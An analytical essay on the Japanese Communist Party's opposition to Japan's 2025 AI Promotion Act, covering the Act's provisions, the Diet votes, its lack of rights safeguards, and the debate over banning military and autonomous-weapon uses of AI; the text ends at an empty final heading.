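# The Japanese Communist Party's opposition to Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act

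## The 2025 AI Promotion Act, the Japanese Communist Party and the votes

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is Japan's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. It promotes the research, development and use of AI and carries no penalties. Most parties in the Diet, Japan's parliament, voted for it in the spring of 2025. The Japanese Communist Party (JCP), a small opposition party, voted against it, mainly because the bill did not ban military use of AI.

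"Military use" here covers anything an army might do with AI, from sorting intelligence to commanding troops to firing weapons. Fully autonomous lethal weapons, which once activated select and attack people without further human involvement, are a small part of that. The government told the Diet that it had no intention of developing such weapons, but the JCP wanted it to renounce military use altogether.

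### The party and Article 9

The JCP was founded in July 1922. The government outlawed it in 1925, and it worked underground or in exile until the Allied occupation legalised it in 1945. Miyamoto Kenji, who became leader in 1958, abandoned the policy of violent revolution and distanced the party from both Moscow and Beijing. The party now pursues its aims through elections, although the latest revision of its programme (Japanese Communist Party, 2020) still traces the party's foundation to "scientific socialism" and devotes a chapter to a future socialist and communist society. The party had about 250,000 members in January 2024 and publishes an official daily newspaper, Akahata.

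The party's strength in the Diet is far more modest. In spring 2025 it held eight of the 465 seats in the House of Representatives, the lower house. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) lists the same number for the eve of the next general election, in February 2026. In the House of Councillors, the upper house, it held eleven of 248 seats. Councillors serve six-year terms and half are elected every three years, so the eleven consisted of seven seats won in 2019 and the four that the Japanese Communist Party (日本共産党, 2022) reported after the July 2022 election. The party has since fallen to seven seats in the upper house and four in the lower.

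The party's view of AI in the armed forces starts from Article 9 of the constitution, in force since 1947. In its first paragraph, the Japanese people renounce war as a sovereign right and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. The second paragraph is stricter on its face and bars Japan from ever maintaining land, sea and air forces or other "war potential". Japan has nevertheless had armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, since 1954. Successive governments have argued that the constitution leaves Japan its right of self-defence, and that the minimum force needed for self-defence is not war potential.

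The JCP rejects that argument. It considers the Self-Defense Forces unconstitutional, according to *How JCP responds to policy differences with other coalition parties* (2020) in Japan Press Weekly, an English-language bulletin that carries the party's news. But it does not propose to disband them at once. It would disarm in stages, completing the last only when an overwhelming majority of the public felt safe without the forces. Shii Kazuo, then the party's leader, gave the same sequence in an interview reported by the bulletin: first a democratic government, then diplomacy to bring peace to the region, and only then the full application of Article 9.

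So the party defends Article 9 against revision while holding that the state already breaches it. Anyone who thinks the Self-Defense Forces are unlawful is unlikely to welcome a law that might help equip them with AI. But the party's staged timetable for dissolving the forces means it expects them to exist for a long time, and a ban on military AI would restrict an active military whose neighbours might not accept the same limit. The party therefore needs reasons for the ban that don't depend on the forces being unlawful, and that people who accept the forces could also consider.

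### How a bill passes the Diet

Most Japanese laws begin as cabinet bills. The cabinet submits a bill to one house, which sends it to a standing committee, where members question ministers and officials before voting. A small party does most of its work on a bill at this stage, because the government has to state its position on the record when it answers. The committee may adopt a supplementary resolution, a non-binding statement of how the government should apply the law. The full house then votes. The other house follows the same steps, and the bill becomes law once both have passed it.

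The conservative Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the period since 1955, and its smaller partner Komeito lost their lower-house majority in October 2024. They therefore needed opposition votes to pass the AI bill there in 2025. They did not need the JCP's votes because larger opposition parties were willing to support the bill.

### What the Act contains

The Act is short, with 28 articles in four chapters plus supplementary provisions. Most of it assigns tasks to the state. The English text below comes from *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), published by Japanese Law Translation, the government's translation service.

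Article 1 states the Act's purpose, which is to improve citizens' lives and soundly develop the national economy through a set of basic principles, a national plan and a headquarters to draw up the plan. Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" to include both technology needed to substitute artificially for the human abilities of cognition, inference and judgement, and technology for information systems that use such technology to process an input and output a result. The definition is based on function and does not distinguish by user or purpose, so a chatbot, a program that reads X-rays and a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage would all seem to fall under it.

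The basic principles stand in Article 3. Apart from a paragraph that ties the Act to older laws on science and digital policy, they run as follows:

- Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI and make its AI industries more competitive internationally.
- The state should promote AI as a whole and by plan, from basic research to everyday use.
- Because AI put to wrong purposes or used by improper methods can facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, the state must take measures such as ensuring transparency.
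- Research and use should go forward under international cooperation, so as to contribute to the peace and development of Japan and the international community.

Articles 4 to 8 then assign duties. The national government must draw up and carry out policy in line with the principles and promote the active use of AI in its own offices. Local governments have a similar duty, suited to their areas. Universities and research institutes are to endeavour to do research, spread the results and train people, and the authorities must respect researchers' independence. Businesses that develop or use AI are to endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. Citizens are to endeavour to deepen their understanding of AI and to cooperate. The difference in verbs is deliberate, as the Japanese original in Japanese Law Translation's parallel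 text shows. Businesses have an obligation to cooperate (協力しなければならない), whereas research institutes and citizens need only make an effort to (協力するよう努める). Even so, a business that refuses to cooperate faces no fine under the Act. The government thought that the Act, the criminal code and sector-specific laws would together be enough.

Under the second chapter, the state is to support research through to practical application, open up computing facilities and data sets for shared use, train specialists, educate the public and help to write international norms. Two of its articles concern harm. Under Article 13, the government issues guidelines in keeping with international norms. Under Article 16, it studies cases in which AI has infringed citizens' rights and uses the findings to give businesses and others guidance, advice and information or to take "other necessary measures". The Japan News'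 *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) adds that the government may disclose the names of companies that use generative AI for unscrupulous purposes. No article mentions publishing names, so this power would presumably have to rest on the open-ended wording of Article 16.

The remaining chapters provide for an AI Basic Plan and an AI Strategic Headquarters. Under Article 18, the plan contains the government's general policy and the measures it will take. The headquarters drafts the plan, and the prime minister submits it to the cabinet for decision and must then publish it without delay. The Diet does not vote on it. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents,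 opinions and explanations.

### The wording on security

The JCP objected to wording in Article 3, paragraph 2, which describes AI in the official translation as "an important technology from the perspective of national security". The Japanese is 安全保障の観点からも重要な技術, more literally "a technology important also from the standpoint of security". The translators added the word "national" and dropped the particle も ("also"), which marks security as an addition to the economic reasons before it. The Japanese term for security, *anzen hoshō*, is ordinarily used for defence policy, though officials also use it in the compound "economic security" for matters such as supply chains. The Act does not define the term.

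The paragraph gives AI's importance for the economy and for security as reasons to keep a research capacity in Japan and raise the competitiveness of its industries. It contains no instruction to build weapons, and the Defense Ministry does not need one, since it develops and buys equipment under other laws.

Nothing elsewhere in the Act excludes or limits defence use. The definition has no exception for the armed forces. Under Article 4, the state is to promote the active use of AI in national administrative bodies, which include the Defense Ministry, and the article lists no exceptions. The defence minister sits in the headquarters along with the other ministers. The reference to peace in the last paragraph of Article 3 comes closest to a restraint, but it would not hinder a government that regards deterrence as a contribution to peace. The warning about "wrong purposes" gives an opponent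 of military AI little more help, because its examples are crime, data leaks and copyright.

The JCP was right that the Act's text leaves military use open, but it is less clear whether the Act encourages such use. On a cautious reading, the Act adds security as a general reason for promoting AI and leaves the cabinet to decide, in the Basic Plan and elsewhere, how much of that promotion should concern defence.

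### From the first draft to enactment

The government had been preparing for about two years. Fukuoka (福岡, 2025), in *AI新法を読み解く*, a law-firm newsletter on the bill, begins the history with the launch of the government's AI Strategy Council on 11 May 2023. A study group on AI legislation followed on 2 August 2024. It released a draft interim report for public comment on 26 December and issued the final version on 4 February 2025. Officials had already taken a draft of the bill, article by article, to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, in January. Their explanatory paper was the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025).

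On 28 February 2025 the cabinet approved the bill and submitted it to the House of Representatives, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence-Related*. The government argued for the bill largely on the grounds that Japan was behind in AI. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States. It also cited a survey in which 9 percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46 percent in the United States and 56 percent in China.

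The lower house's Cabinet Committee voted first, passing the bill on 18 April, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The Liberal Democrats and Komeito voted in favour, as did the Constitutional Democratic Party, then the largest opposition party, and the Osaka-based Nippon Ishin no Kai. The JCP and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against. Before the vote, the JCP's Shiokawa Tetsuya had pressed the government to renounce military use of AI.

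Sources conflict on the date of the committee vote. The government's copy of the resolution that the House of Representatives Cabinet Committee attached to the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), is dated 24 April. But Japan Press Weekly described the vote as already past in a report dated 20 April, so the 18th is more likely to be correct. The 24th is most likely the date of the plenary vote, which the lower house also held in April, and a clerk could easily have put it on the copy.

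The resolution's fifteen points show what the majority worried about. They include human dignity, sexual deepfakes (above all those made from images of children), Japanese-language models, trade secrets and intellectual property. In the fourteenth, the committee asked the government to consider risk-based regulation if existing laws proved unable to deal with new dangers. None of the points covers military use, although the committee could have included a reservation about weapons without binding the government, since supplementary resolutions have no legal force.

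The upper house considered the bill in plenary session on 16 May. In committee on 27 May, Inoue Satoshi of the JCP opposed the bill as it stood and demanded that it include a ban on military use, as Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025) reports. The full house passed the bill the next day, making it law. The Japan News lists five parties in favour: the Liberal Democrats, Komeito, the Constitutional Democrats, Nippon Ishin (listed as the Japan Innovation Party) and the Democratic Party for the People, a centrist party missing from Japan Press Weekly's list for the lower-house committee. A Jiji report from the same day, published by Tuoi Tre News as *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025), also lists the ruling bloc, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin among the supporters. The JCP and Reiwa again voted against the bill.

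Japan Press Weekly and The Japan News both name the parties but report only a majority vote, without counts. The Japan News describes the law's basic objective as international competitiveness, while Japan Press Weekly introduces it as a law that might lead to "highly-lethal weapons".

The Act came into force in two steps, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). The government promulgated it on 4 June 2025, and the principles, duties and basic measures took effect that day. The chapters on the Basic Plan and the headquarters took effect on 1 September, just within the three months the Diet had allowed.

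## Rights safeguards and surveillance: the dispute over a law without penalties

The government deliberately left penalties out of the AI Promotion Act. Ministers believed that Japan used too little AI, partly because people feared it, and wanted to ease that fear without slowing developers down.

### From low use to a light law

The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill used international comparisons to argue for it. The outline cited the gap in private investment, a communications ministry survey on the use of generative AI, and a survey by the accounting firm KPMG on what people thought of the rules.

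| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules and laws make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

Of the four countries, Japan had the lowest AI use, the least trust in existing rules and the strongest demand for regulation. Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the government's study group, also says the official reasons for the bill were the lag and the public's growing unease.

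In an explanatory paper taken to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau in January 2025, the Cabinet Office argued that unease was a major reason why AI had not spread in Japan. It cited two surveys from 2024. In one, more than half of the respondents who did not want to use AI in future, or felt unable to, gave worries about accuracy, safety, privacy or the like as a reason. In the other, about 80 percent of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious, while about 70 percent of those who had not were more anxious than hopeful. The second result is weak evidence that anxiety keeps people from using AI, because using it may itself make people more hopeful. Trust in the rules also does not correspond closely to use across countries. Germans trusted their country's rules more than Americans trusted theirs, but used generative AI less.

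Strict rules can give people reason for confidence, and 77 percent of Japanese respondents wanted some kind of regulation. The government nevertheless chose a lighter approach. Its paper began with examples of misuse, such as training a model to help amateurs write malware, imitating someone's voice for fraud, or typing customers' details into a system without knowing who will see them. Criminal and data-protection law already covered much of this, and the outline presented the new law as an addition to the criminal code and sector-specific laws. It would add guidelines, investigation, advice and information for the public.

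Officials saw no particular problem with guidelines that had no compulsory force. The guidelines were based on international norms, such as those of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had led in the G7, and those norms did not require governments to compel compliance. The bill would include a review clause because AI was developing too fast for anyone to foresee all its risks.

The government's own figures weaken this argument. Only 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe, yet the government proposed to rely on existing laws. The government could answer that most people do not know what those laws forbid. The January paper mentions "vague" concerns, and Article 8 of the Act asks citizens to learn more about AI. But if the problem was ignorance of the law, a publicity campaign might have helped as much as a statute.

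Doubts about the balance also came from the right. The Japan News, the English-language paper of the conservative Yomiuri Shimbun, acknowledged that the bill was a shift for a government that had at first been wary of statutory regulation. But its *AI Bill* (2025) said the government still prioritized development, and urged the government and the parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective.

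Ministers kept to their reasoning after the Act passed. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the panel heard at a meeting in November 2025 that the coming Basic Plan and guidelines were the key to dispelling public unease and thereby promoting AI use.

### Why the government wanted a statute

Japan's government had already issued AI guidelines for businesses without a new law, so the Cabinet Office had to explain to the Legislation Bureau why it needed one.

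The Cabinet Office justified the bill mostly on organisational grounds. The Basic Act on Science, Technology and Innovation of 1995 covers research, and the Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society of 2021 covers the use of information. AI research, product development and everyday use happen almost at once, and the Cabinet Office argued that neither act, nor the councils working in those fields, could oversee all three. Neither act had any provision on national security either. Officials modelled the bill on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which also covers everything from research to practical use.

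Rights played a smaller part in the case for the bill. They were the basis for one of its four new principles, transparency, and officials justified even that one partly by arguing that harm to people's rights would discourage others from using AI. The paper treats bias mainly as a technical fault. In its account, skewed training data make a system less reliable, so developers should be open about how they trained it.

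Some members of the government's own expert panels wanted more safeguards. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the panels' joint meeting on 4 February 2025, records their remarks without names. One remark was that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could outweigh innovation in the short term. Another was that consumers should be protected against discrimination by AI and invasions of privacy. There was also a proposal for an independent body to audit the new headquarters on sensitive matters, such as trade secrets and security, where the headquarters could not publish its reasoning.

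The panels had 4,557 public comments to consider. About 2,000 individuals wrote most of them, chiefly about disinformation and regulation. The 38 organisations that responded were more worried that investigations and certification schemes would become excessive. The secretariat added labour law and the law on suicide prevention to its list of laws relevant to AI's risks, but told the members the substance of the report had not changed. Taira Masaaki, the digital minister, said the government would keep its aim of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country. No member objected to the final text.

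### What the Act offers a person whom AI has harmed

A law can safeguard rights in four ways: by prohibiting certain uses of AI, imposing duties on those who build or use it, giving a remedy to people who are harmed, or creating a supervisor independent of the government and the industry.

Article 3 of the Act warns of AI being used for wrong purposes or by improper methods and requires measures against this, but the Act does not prohibit any use of AI.

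Article 7 of the Act does require businesses to cooperate with government measures. According to Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025), this lets the government require their cooperation in investigations into misuse. But businesses owe this duty to the state, and the Act does not oblige them to tell people that an AI system has assessed them, to test the system for bias or to explain a result.

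When the state studies a case of harm under Article 16, it gives guidance and advice to research institutes, businesses and "other people" (Japanese Law Translation's wording). The article gives the victim no complaint procedure and no claim to compensation. In their January paper, officials expected such studies to lead to public alerts, reviews of existing systems and further policies to promote AI.

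The headquarters that acts as supervisor consists of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet, so the same people promote AI and investigate the harm it does. The Cabinet Office's science and technology bureau handles the headquarters' administrative work.

So the Act has one weak duty and none of the other safeguards. A defender would reply that it is a framework law and that the safeguards belong in other laws, which is fair if those laws contain them.

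Suppose a company sorts job applications with an AI system trained on its past hiring decisions, and the system marks applicants down for career gaps, which more women than men have. A woman the company rejects suspects that she was marked down for such a gap. Under the AI Promotion Act, she can report this to the government, which may investigate. The company must cooperate. Officials can advise it to change the system, and they can warn the public about similar ones. The company faces no fine under the Act for ignoring the advice, and the applicant gets no compensation or explanation.

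Labour law gives her more protection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act requires employers to treat women and men equally in recruitment and hiring, and the labour ministry can publish the name of an employer that ignores its recommendations. She can also sue for damages under the Civil Code, but she would have to prove what happened inside a system she has never seen. The equal-opportunity law also covers indirect discrimination, meaning neutral criteria that disadvantage one sex, but only for a short list of practices such as height and strength requirements. Career gaps are not on that list, so a system that marked applicants down for them might be legal even if it had much the same effect as marking applicants down for being women, which would plainly break the law. The government was right that existing law covers biased hiring, but that law is weakest against the kind of bias an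 AI system is likely to pick up from old data.

A person whom the police stop because of a false face-recognition match would be worse off. Article 7's duty to cooperate applies to businesses, not the police, and Article 4 encourages the state to use more AI in its own offices. The person could seek compensation under the State Redress Act, but would have to show that an official had acted unlawfully, either intentionally or negligently, and an officer who trusted the match may not have been negligent or intended any wrong.

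### What the two committees asked for

The Cabinet Committees of both houses noticed some of these gaps. The upper house's committee adopted a twenty-point resolution on 27 May 2025, following the lower house's resolution. Both committees asked the government to protect personal information and other rights when public bodies and businesses use AI.

Both resolutions also address companies that ignore government advice. The lower house's committee asked the government to study effective measures against such companies, but only where a serious risk might arise. The upper house's committee dropped that condition and added overseas businesses, which matters because, as both committees acknowledged, most generative AI services used in Japan are foreign. But both committees also told the government not to burden businesses too heavily or demand too much disclosure when it investigates them.

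Only the upper house's resolution mentions discrimination. It calls for more research into techniques that reduce discrimination and prejudice, and for the government to encourage businesses to prevent improper output. These measures might improve the hiring system in the example, but they would not help the rejected applicant challenge the result. Neither resolution mentions surveillance or the police.

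A committee's resolution does not bind the government, because it is not part of the enacted law and no court can enforce it. Ministers have a political reason to take it seriously, since they will face the same committees again. But even a government that followed it fully could move slowly, because the points on uncooperative companies and risk-based regulation ask it to study the matter and then take whatever measures prove necessary.

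The review clause, by contrast, is part of the law. The version that officials explained in January would have required the government to consider further measures, including legislation, when risks that were not yet apparent emerged or seemed likely to. Biased hiring systems were a familiar problem by 2025, so that version would not obviously have covered them.

### The JCP's surveillance argument and the cyber defence bill

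There is little sign that the JCP attacked the AI bill's missing safeguards in debate, though they would have given it ample grounds for criticism. Japan Press Weekly's reports on Shiokawa's questions in April 2025 and Inoue's in May cover only military use and don't mention privacy, discrimination or surveillance. The reports are only a few paragraphs long, so the two men may have raised rights as well. But the bulletin carries the party's news, so it would probably have included a point that the party considered central.

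The party did make a detailed argument about surveillance that spring, but against a different bill, on "active cyber defence". That bill was to let the government collect communications data to detect cyberattacks, and let the police and the Self-Defense Forces break into the computers behind an attack and disable them. When the lower house took it up on 18 March 2025, Shiokawa said that collecting such data without consent violated the constitutional rights to secrecy of communications and privacy. He also objected that the police and the forces would not need a court warrant to break into suspected sources of attacks and disable them. Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru replied that the collection was "inevitable due to a high public interest in preventing cyberattacks", according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa criticizes bill on active cyber defense for violating Constitution* (2025).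 Ishiba thus argued that the bill's purpose justified it, without disputing that it touched a constitutional right.

Shiokawa got more specific answers in committee eight days later, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Cyber defense bill allows collection and use of private information without consent* (2025). The bill allowed the government to make agreements with private businesses, including infrastructure operators and home appliance makers, to obtain communications data. Koyanagi Seiji of the Cabinet Secretariat said it would be difficult to obtain consent from individual users. He also confirmed that, if the parties to an agreement consented, the government, the police and the Self-Defense Forces could use the data for purposes other than preventing damage from cyberattacks. Taira, the digital minister, added that the purpose was "not necessarily limited to specific damage prevention".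 Shiokawa feared that the authorities would use the information to monitor civic organisations and social movements.

The factual part of this argument is strong, because officials conceded it. The users are not parties to the agreement, so requiring the parties' consent does little to protect them. The fear about civic groups is more speculative, because the answers show that the bill allowed such monitoring, but not that anyone planned it. The Diet passed the bill on 16 May 2025. The law did at least set up an independent commission to oversee data collection, which the AI Promotion Act does not.

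These exchanges about the cyber defence bill were separate from the case against the AI bill. The AI Promotion Act gives the state no new power to collect data, and neither report on the cyber defence bill mentions AI. The two laws could interact in practice, since AI makes it easier to search large volumes of communications data and Article 4 of the AI Promotion Act promotes its use in government, with no exception for the police. Japan Press Weekly does not report any JCP member making this point in 2025.

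### The 2026 change to the personal data law

On 10 July 2026, thirteen months after the AI Promotion Act passed, the Diet loosened the law on personal data, one of the existing laws that were supposed to make a stricter AI law unnecessary. The upper house enacted the revision, which the lower house had passed in May. Businesses and others will be able to collect personal data and provide it to others without the consent of the individuals concerned, solely for statistical analysis and AI development. The revision is meant to make Japan more competitive in AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*.

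The revision also strengthens safeguards against misuse, though Jiji Press does not describe them. They matter because the exemption removes the need for consent, which lets people refuse before anyone uses their data. Their main protection is then the limit on what the data can be used for, but people who do not know that a company has their data cannot check whether it keeps to that limit, so someone else has to. Japan has an independent regulator for personal data, the Personal Information Protection Commission, so the state is better equipped to police this exemption than to pursue a company that ignores advice under the AI Promotion Act.

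The JCP voted against the revision, this time with wider support. The Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito, which had both supported the AI Promotion Act, also opposed it, as did Sanseito, a right-wing populist party. They said concerns remained that the change could disadvantage the public. The Liberal Democrats and their coalition partner passed it with help from the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, a small party founded by an AI engineer. The revision is to take effect, in principle, within two years of promulgation. Regulations and guidelines will set the detailed rules, presumably including the line between AI development and other business use.

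## Military use of AI: the case for a ban and the government's answers

In committees of both houses, the JCP opposed the AI bill over the military use of AI, and a minister and a Defence Ministry official replied. The party hardly used the privacy argument against the bill. Japan Press Weekly's reports are brief and may not give the replies in full.

### The two exchanges

In the lower house's Cabinet Committee in April 2025, Shiokawa Tetsuya cited the bill's description of AI as important for security, then raised Japan's existing joint research with the United States, agreed in December 2023, on AI for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside next-generation fighter jets. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, one of Japan's main defence contractors, had shown a concept for such an aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. Kegoya Masanori, the Defence Ministry's deputy director general for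 cyber security and information technology, left open the possibility of an armed version. He replied that the ministry had yet to determine the drone's capabilities, according to Japan Press Weekly.

As an example of where he thought this would lead, Shiokawa cited a drone with an AI pilot that the US Air Force had designated a "fighter" in March. He said it chose targets by itself under rough human instructions. He found it unacceptable for a country with Article 9 to develop such technology with the Americans, and demanded a ban on AI in deadly weapons. Kiuchi Minoru, the minister for science and technology policy, answered that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. "It's not just about fully autonomous or semi-autonomous," Shiokawa said. He wanted the government to renounce all military use of AI.

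Kiuchi's assurance did not clearly cover the drones they were discussing, because a drone that works under rough human instructions still has some human involvement. But Shiokawa had also moved, within a few sentences, from AI in deadly weapons to AI for any military purpose, and nothing he had said about drones supported this much broader demand.

Inoue Satoshi raised the subject in the upper house on 27 May, citing evidence about the ground forces. Their chief of staff, Morishita Yasunori, had said in a February speech that AI and unmanned technology would change fighting dramatically, and that his forces would strengthen themselves to become more lethal. The 2025 budget included the first money for the ground forces to introduce attack drones. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had said after meeting his Japanese counterpart in March that he looked forward to improving "our war fighting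 capabilities, our lethality, and our readiness". Inoue asked whether the ministry would let the ground forces become more lethal in the way Hegseth wanted. Kegoya replied that greater lethality would be "one factor involved in terms of reducing our human casualties", according to Japan Press Weekly. Inoue concluded that the bill would open the way to AI weapons that find, identify and kill.

Kegoya did not deny the aim. He defended it.

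### The government's policy on military AI

The government set out its view of military AI in a working paper for the United Nations dated 11 April 2025, a week before the lower-house committee voted. It expected AI to make operations more precise, speed up analysis, reduce human error and save personnel, and it thought proper use could protect civilians better. It also accepted that misuse, bias and unintended results could make conflicts easier to start or cause them to escalate. In its view, existing international law applies to military AI, states should use AI responsibly, and humans remain accountable for the effects.

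In the same month that Shiokawa asked ministers to renounce military AI, the government told the UN that it meant to use AI in seven fields, all priorities in the Defence Ministry's basic policy of July 2024: detecting and identifying targets, gathering and analysing information, command and control, logistics, unmanned equipment, cyber security and office work. These fields cover most of what armed forces do.

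The paper also warned that discussions treating particular AI technologies as a problem could discourage civilian research. This is a weaker objection to the JCP's position than it may seem, because a ban on military use would restrict what the forces do, not the technology itself. Companies that sell to both military and civilian customers would still have to work out what the ban covered.

On 6 June 2025, two days after the promulgation of the AI Promotion Act, Defence Minister Nakatani Gen announced a guideline on responsible AI in the research and development of defence equipment. He cited new ways of warfare and Japan's rapidly declining population as reasons for using AI, according to Japan Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025). According to The Defense Post's *Japan Sets Hard Line on Military AI*, the ministry first labels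 a project high-risk or low-risk, depending on how much AI shapes the weapon's destructive power. A high-risk project must then pass a legal review showing that it complies with international law and keeps humans in control. The ministry shuts down projects that fail.

The AI Promotion Act imposes nothing as strict on civilian companies. But ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, as The Japan Times points out, and they depend on contractors to disclose data that the contractors regard as intellectual property. In its summary, the ministry also hoped that the guideline's clear rules would help companies know what to expect and so lead to more AI in defence equipment.

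### The party's argument, taken apart

Neither Shiokawa nor Inoue set out a formal argument, but their questions add up to one:

1. The Act promotes AI as a technology important for security.
2. The Defence Ministry is already seeking weapons that use AI.
3. The Act will therefore help the ministry to get them.
4. Human supervision does not make such weapons acceptable.
5. So the law must ban military use of AI.

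The wording of Article 3 supports the opening premise. The government's own statements make it hard to argue that "security" there means secure supply chains. Its UN paper said that civilian and security technology had become extremely difficult to tell apart in practice, and the defence minister said much the same at a ministry meeting in June 2026. If they are right, promoting one means promoting the other. The phrase may matter less than the party supposed, however. An early Cabinet Office (内閣府) outline of the bill had the same goals of research capacity and competitive industries but did not mention security, although the outline could simply have omitted that reason.

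Good evidence also supports the claim that the ministry wants AI weapons, or at least AI in its weapons. Its research projects include AI for unmanned aircraft, from fiscal 2022 to 2027, and an unmanned combat-support vessel, from fiscal 2024 to 2030. For fiscal 2026 it set aside 100.1 billion yen for unmanned equipment, whose uses include targeting and attack, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026). Not all of this equipment necessarily uses AI, since a soldier can steer an attack drone by video with little or no AI. The fact that Mitsubishi Heavy has shown a concept also does not mean the ministry has ordered it. Still, the ministry puts target detection first on its list of uses for AI, so it is not in a strong position to dispute the claim.

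#### Does defence research need the Act?

The same evidence counts against the claim that the Act will help. Yamaguchi (2026) notes that Japan's defence establishment began working on AI in the mid-2010s. The defence ministry has run a programme to introduce AI since fiscal 2020, with a budget of about 118 million yen for advice and training in fiscal 2025. Its policy, its aircraft research and the agreement with Washington all came before the bill. The June 2025 guideline came just after the Act, but the ministry issued it to carry out its own 2024 policy. Every project Shiokawa and Inoue named had started, or at least had funding or a plan, without the Act.

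The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, is the Act's main instrument, so any direct help the Act gives to military AI would most likely come through it. In November 2026 the Defence Ministry stated in a new policy, the Defense AI Vision, that it had taken the plan and related laws into account, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026). This connects defence policy with the Act, but only weakly. The ministry presents the Vision as a development of its own 2024 policy and leaves projects and deadlines to an implementation plan that it will write itself. 日本時事新聞 identifies no project, money or power that the Vision gets from the Basic Plan. The government's one-page outline of the Act mentions security among the principles but lists no defence measure.

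The Act more plausibly helps the military indirectly. Defence contractors can hire engineers whom the state trains under the Act and use models that Japanese companies build. In August 2026 the government was considering putting Japanese AI at the core of the forces' command system, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026). It could hardly do so without a capable domestic AI industry, which the Act is meant to build. Deleting the word "security" from Article 3 would not have prevented this indirect help, since it comes from the growth of the industry as a whole.

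The JCP could drop its claim that the Act helps the military and keep much of its case. That claim is a reason to vote against the bill, but the case for a ban doesn't depend on it. If military AI is wrong, the Diet should forbid it whether or not this Act makes it more likely. Japan's first AI law was an obvious place for the ban, though the law governing the Self-Defense Forces would have served as well.

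#### Is human supervision enough?

Shiokawa asserted that military use of AI isn't permissible, and Japan Press Weekly reports no argument beyond Article 9. If the constitution forbids armed forces, it forbids all their weapons, with or without AI, so this argument gives no reason to single out AI.

A better argument is that a person who must approve a target within seconds, using information a machine has selected, may approve almost anything the machine proposes. The Defence Ministry recognises this danger, which psychologists call automation bias. In the 2026 Vision, the ministry requires training against it and tells personnel to compare AI proposals with other information, but training helps only if they have time to make the comparison.

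The counterarguments are Kegoya's point about casualties and the government's hope for greater precision. Kegoya's point is that drones can keep Japan's own personnel out of danger, which is no reason to think people on the other side would be safer. Greater precision might help civilians, but only if the system has identified the target correctly. Both arguments show what Japan might lose by refusing the technology, depending on which uses a ban would cover, but neither shows that supervision works.

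### Two bans and three cases

Shiokawa's two demands, and the government's assurance, come apart when applied to particular systems.

A drone ordered to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley might find them, choose among them and fire without anyone approving each shot. Japan's UN paper on autonomous weapons describes the systems at issue as those that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. The drone fits that description, so a ban using those words would forbid it. Yet the government's assurance concerns "fully autonomous" weapons beyond the reach of human involvement, and a minister could say that a commander was involved in choosing the valley. The assurance is also only a statement of intention, which a later cabinet could drop without asking the Diet. The JCP found a real gap, which a statutory ban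 on autonomous weapons using Japan's own definition would close.

Suppose software ranks fifty possible targets and an officer picks from the top of the list. A ban on autonomous weapons does not apply because a person makes the final decision, even if the officer knows little about how the software ranked the targets. A ban on all military use of AI would stop the system, and an intermediate rule requiring an independent check of each target, with enough time to make it, might also do so. The concern about speed is strongest in this case, and Kiuchi's assurance does not help.

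Logistics planning is the hardest case for the party. A program that forecasts which spare parts a base will need and plans their delivery kills nobody, and the same forces use the same lorries for earthquake relief. A ban on all military use of AI would forbid such a program, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not. Good logistics do make it easier to fight a war, but so do ordinary spreadsheets. People who accept the Self-Defense Forces have little reason to object to better logistics unless they want the forces to be weaker in general.

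Shiokawa's original demand, a ban on AI in deadly weapons, was the better one, especially if it extended to software that selects targets. His later demand was broader than he could defend. Even the narrower ban would bind only Japan. Japan has accepted such a limit before, with its policy of not possessing or making nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country, but it did so under American nuclear protection.

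### The 2026 dispute over command software

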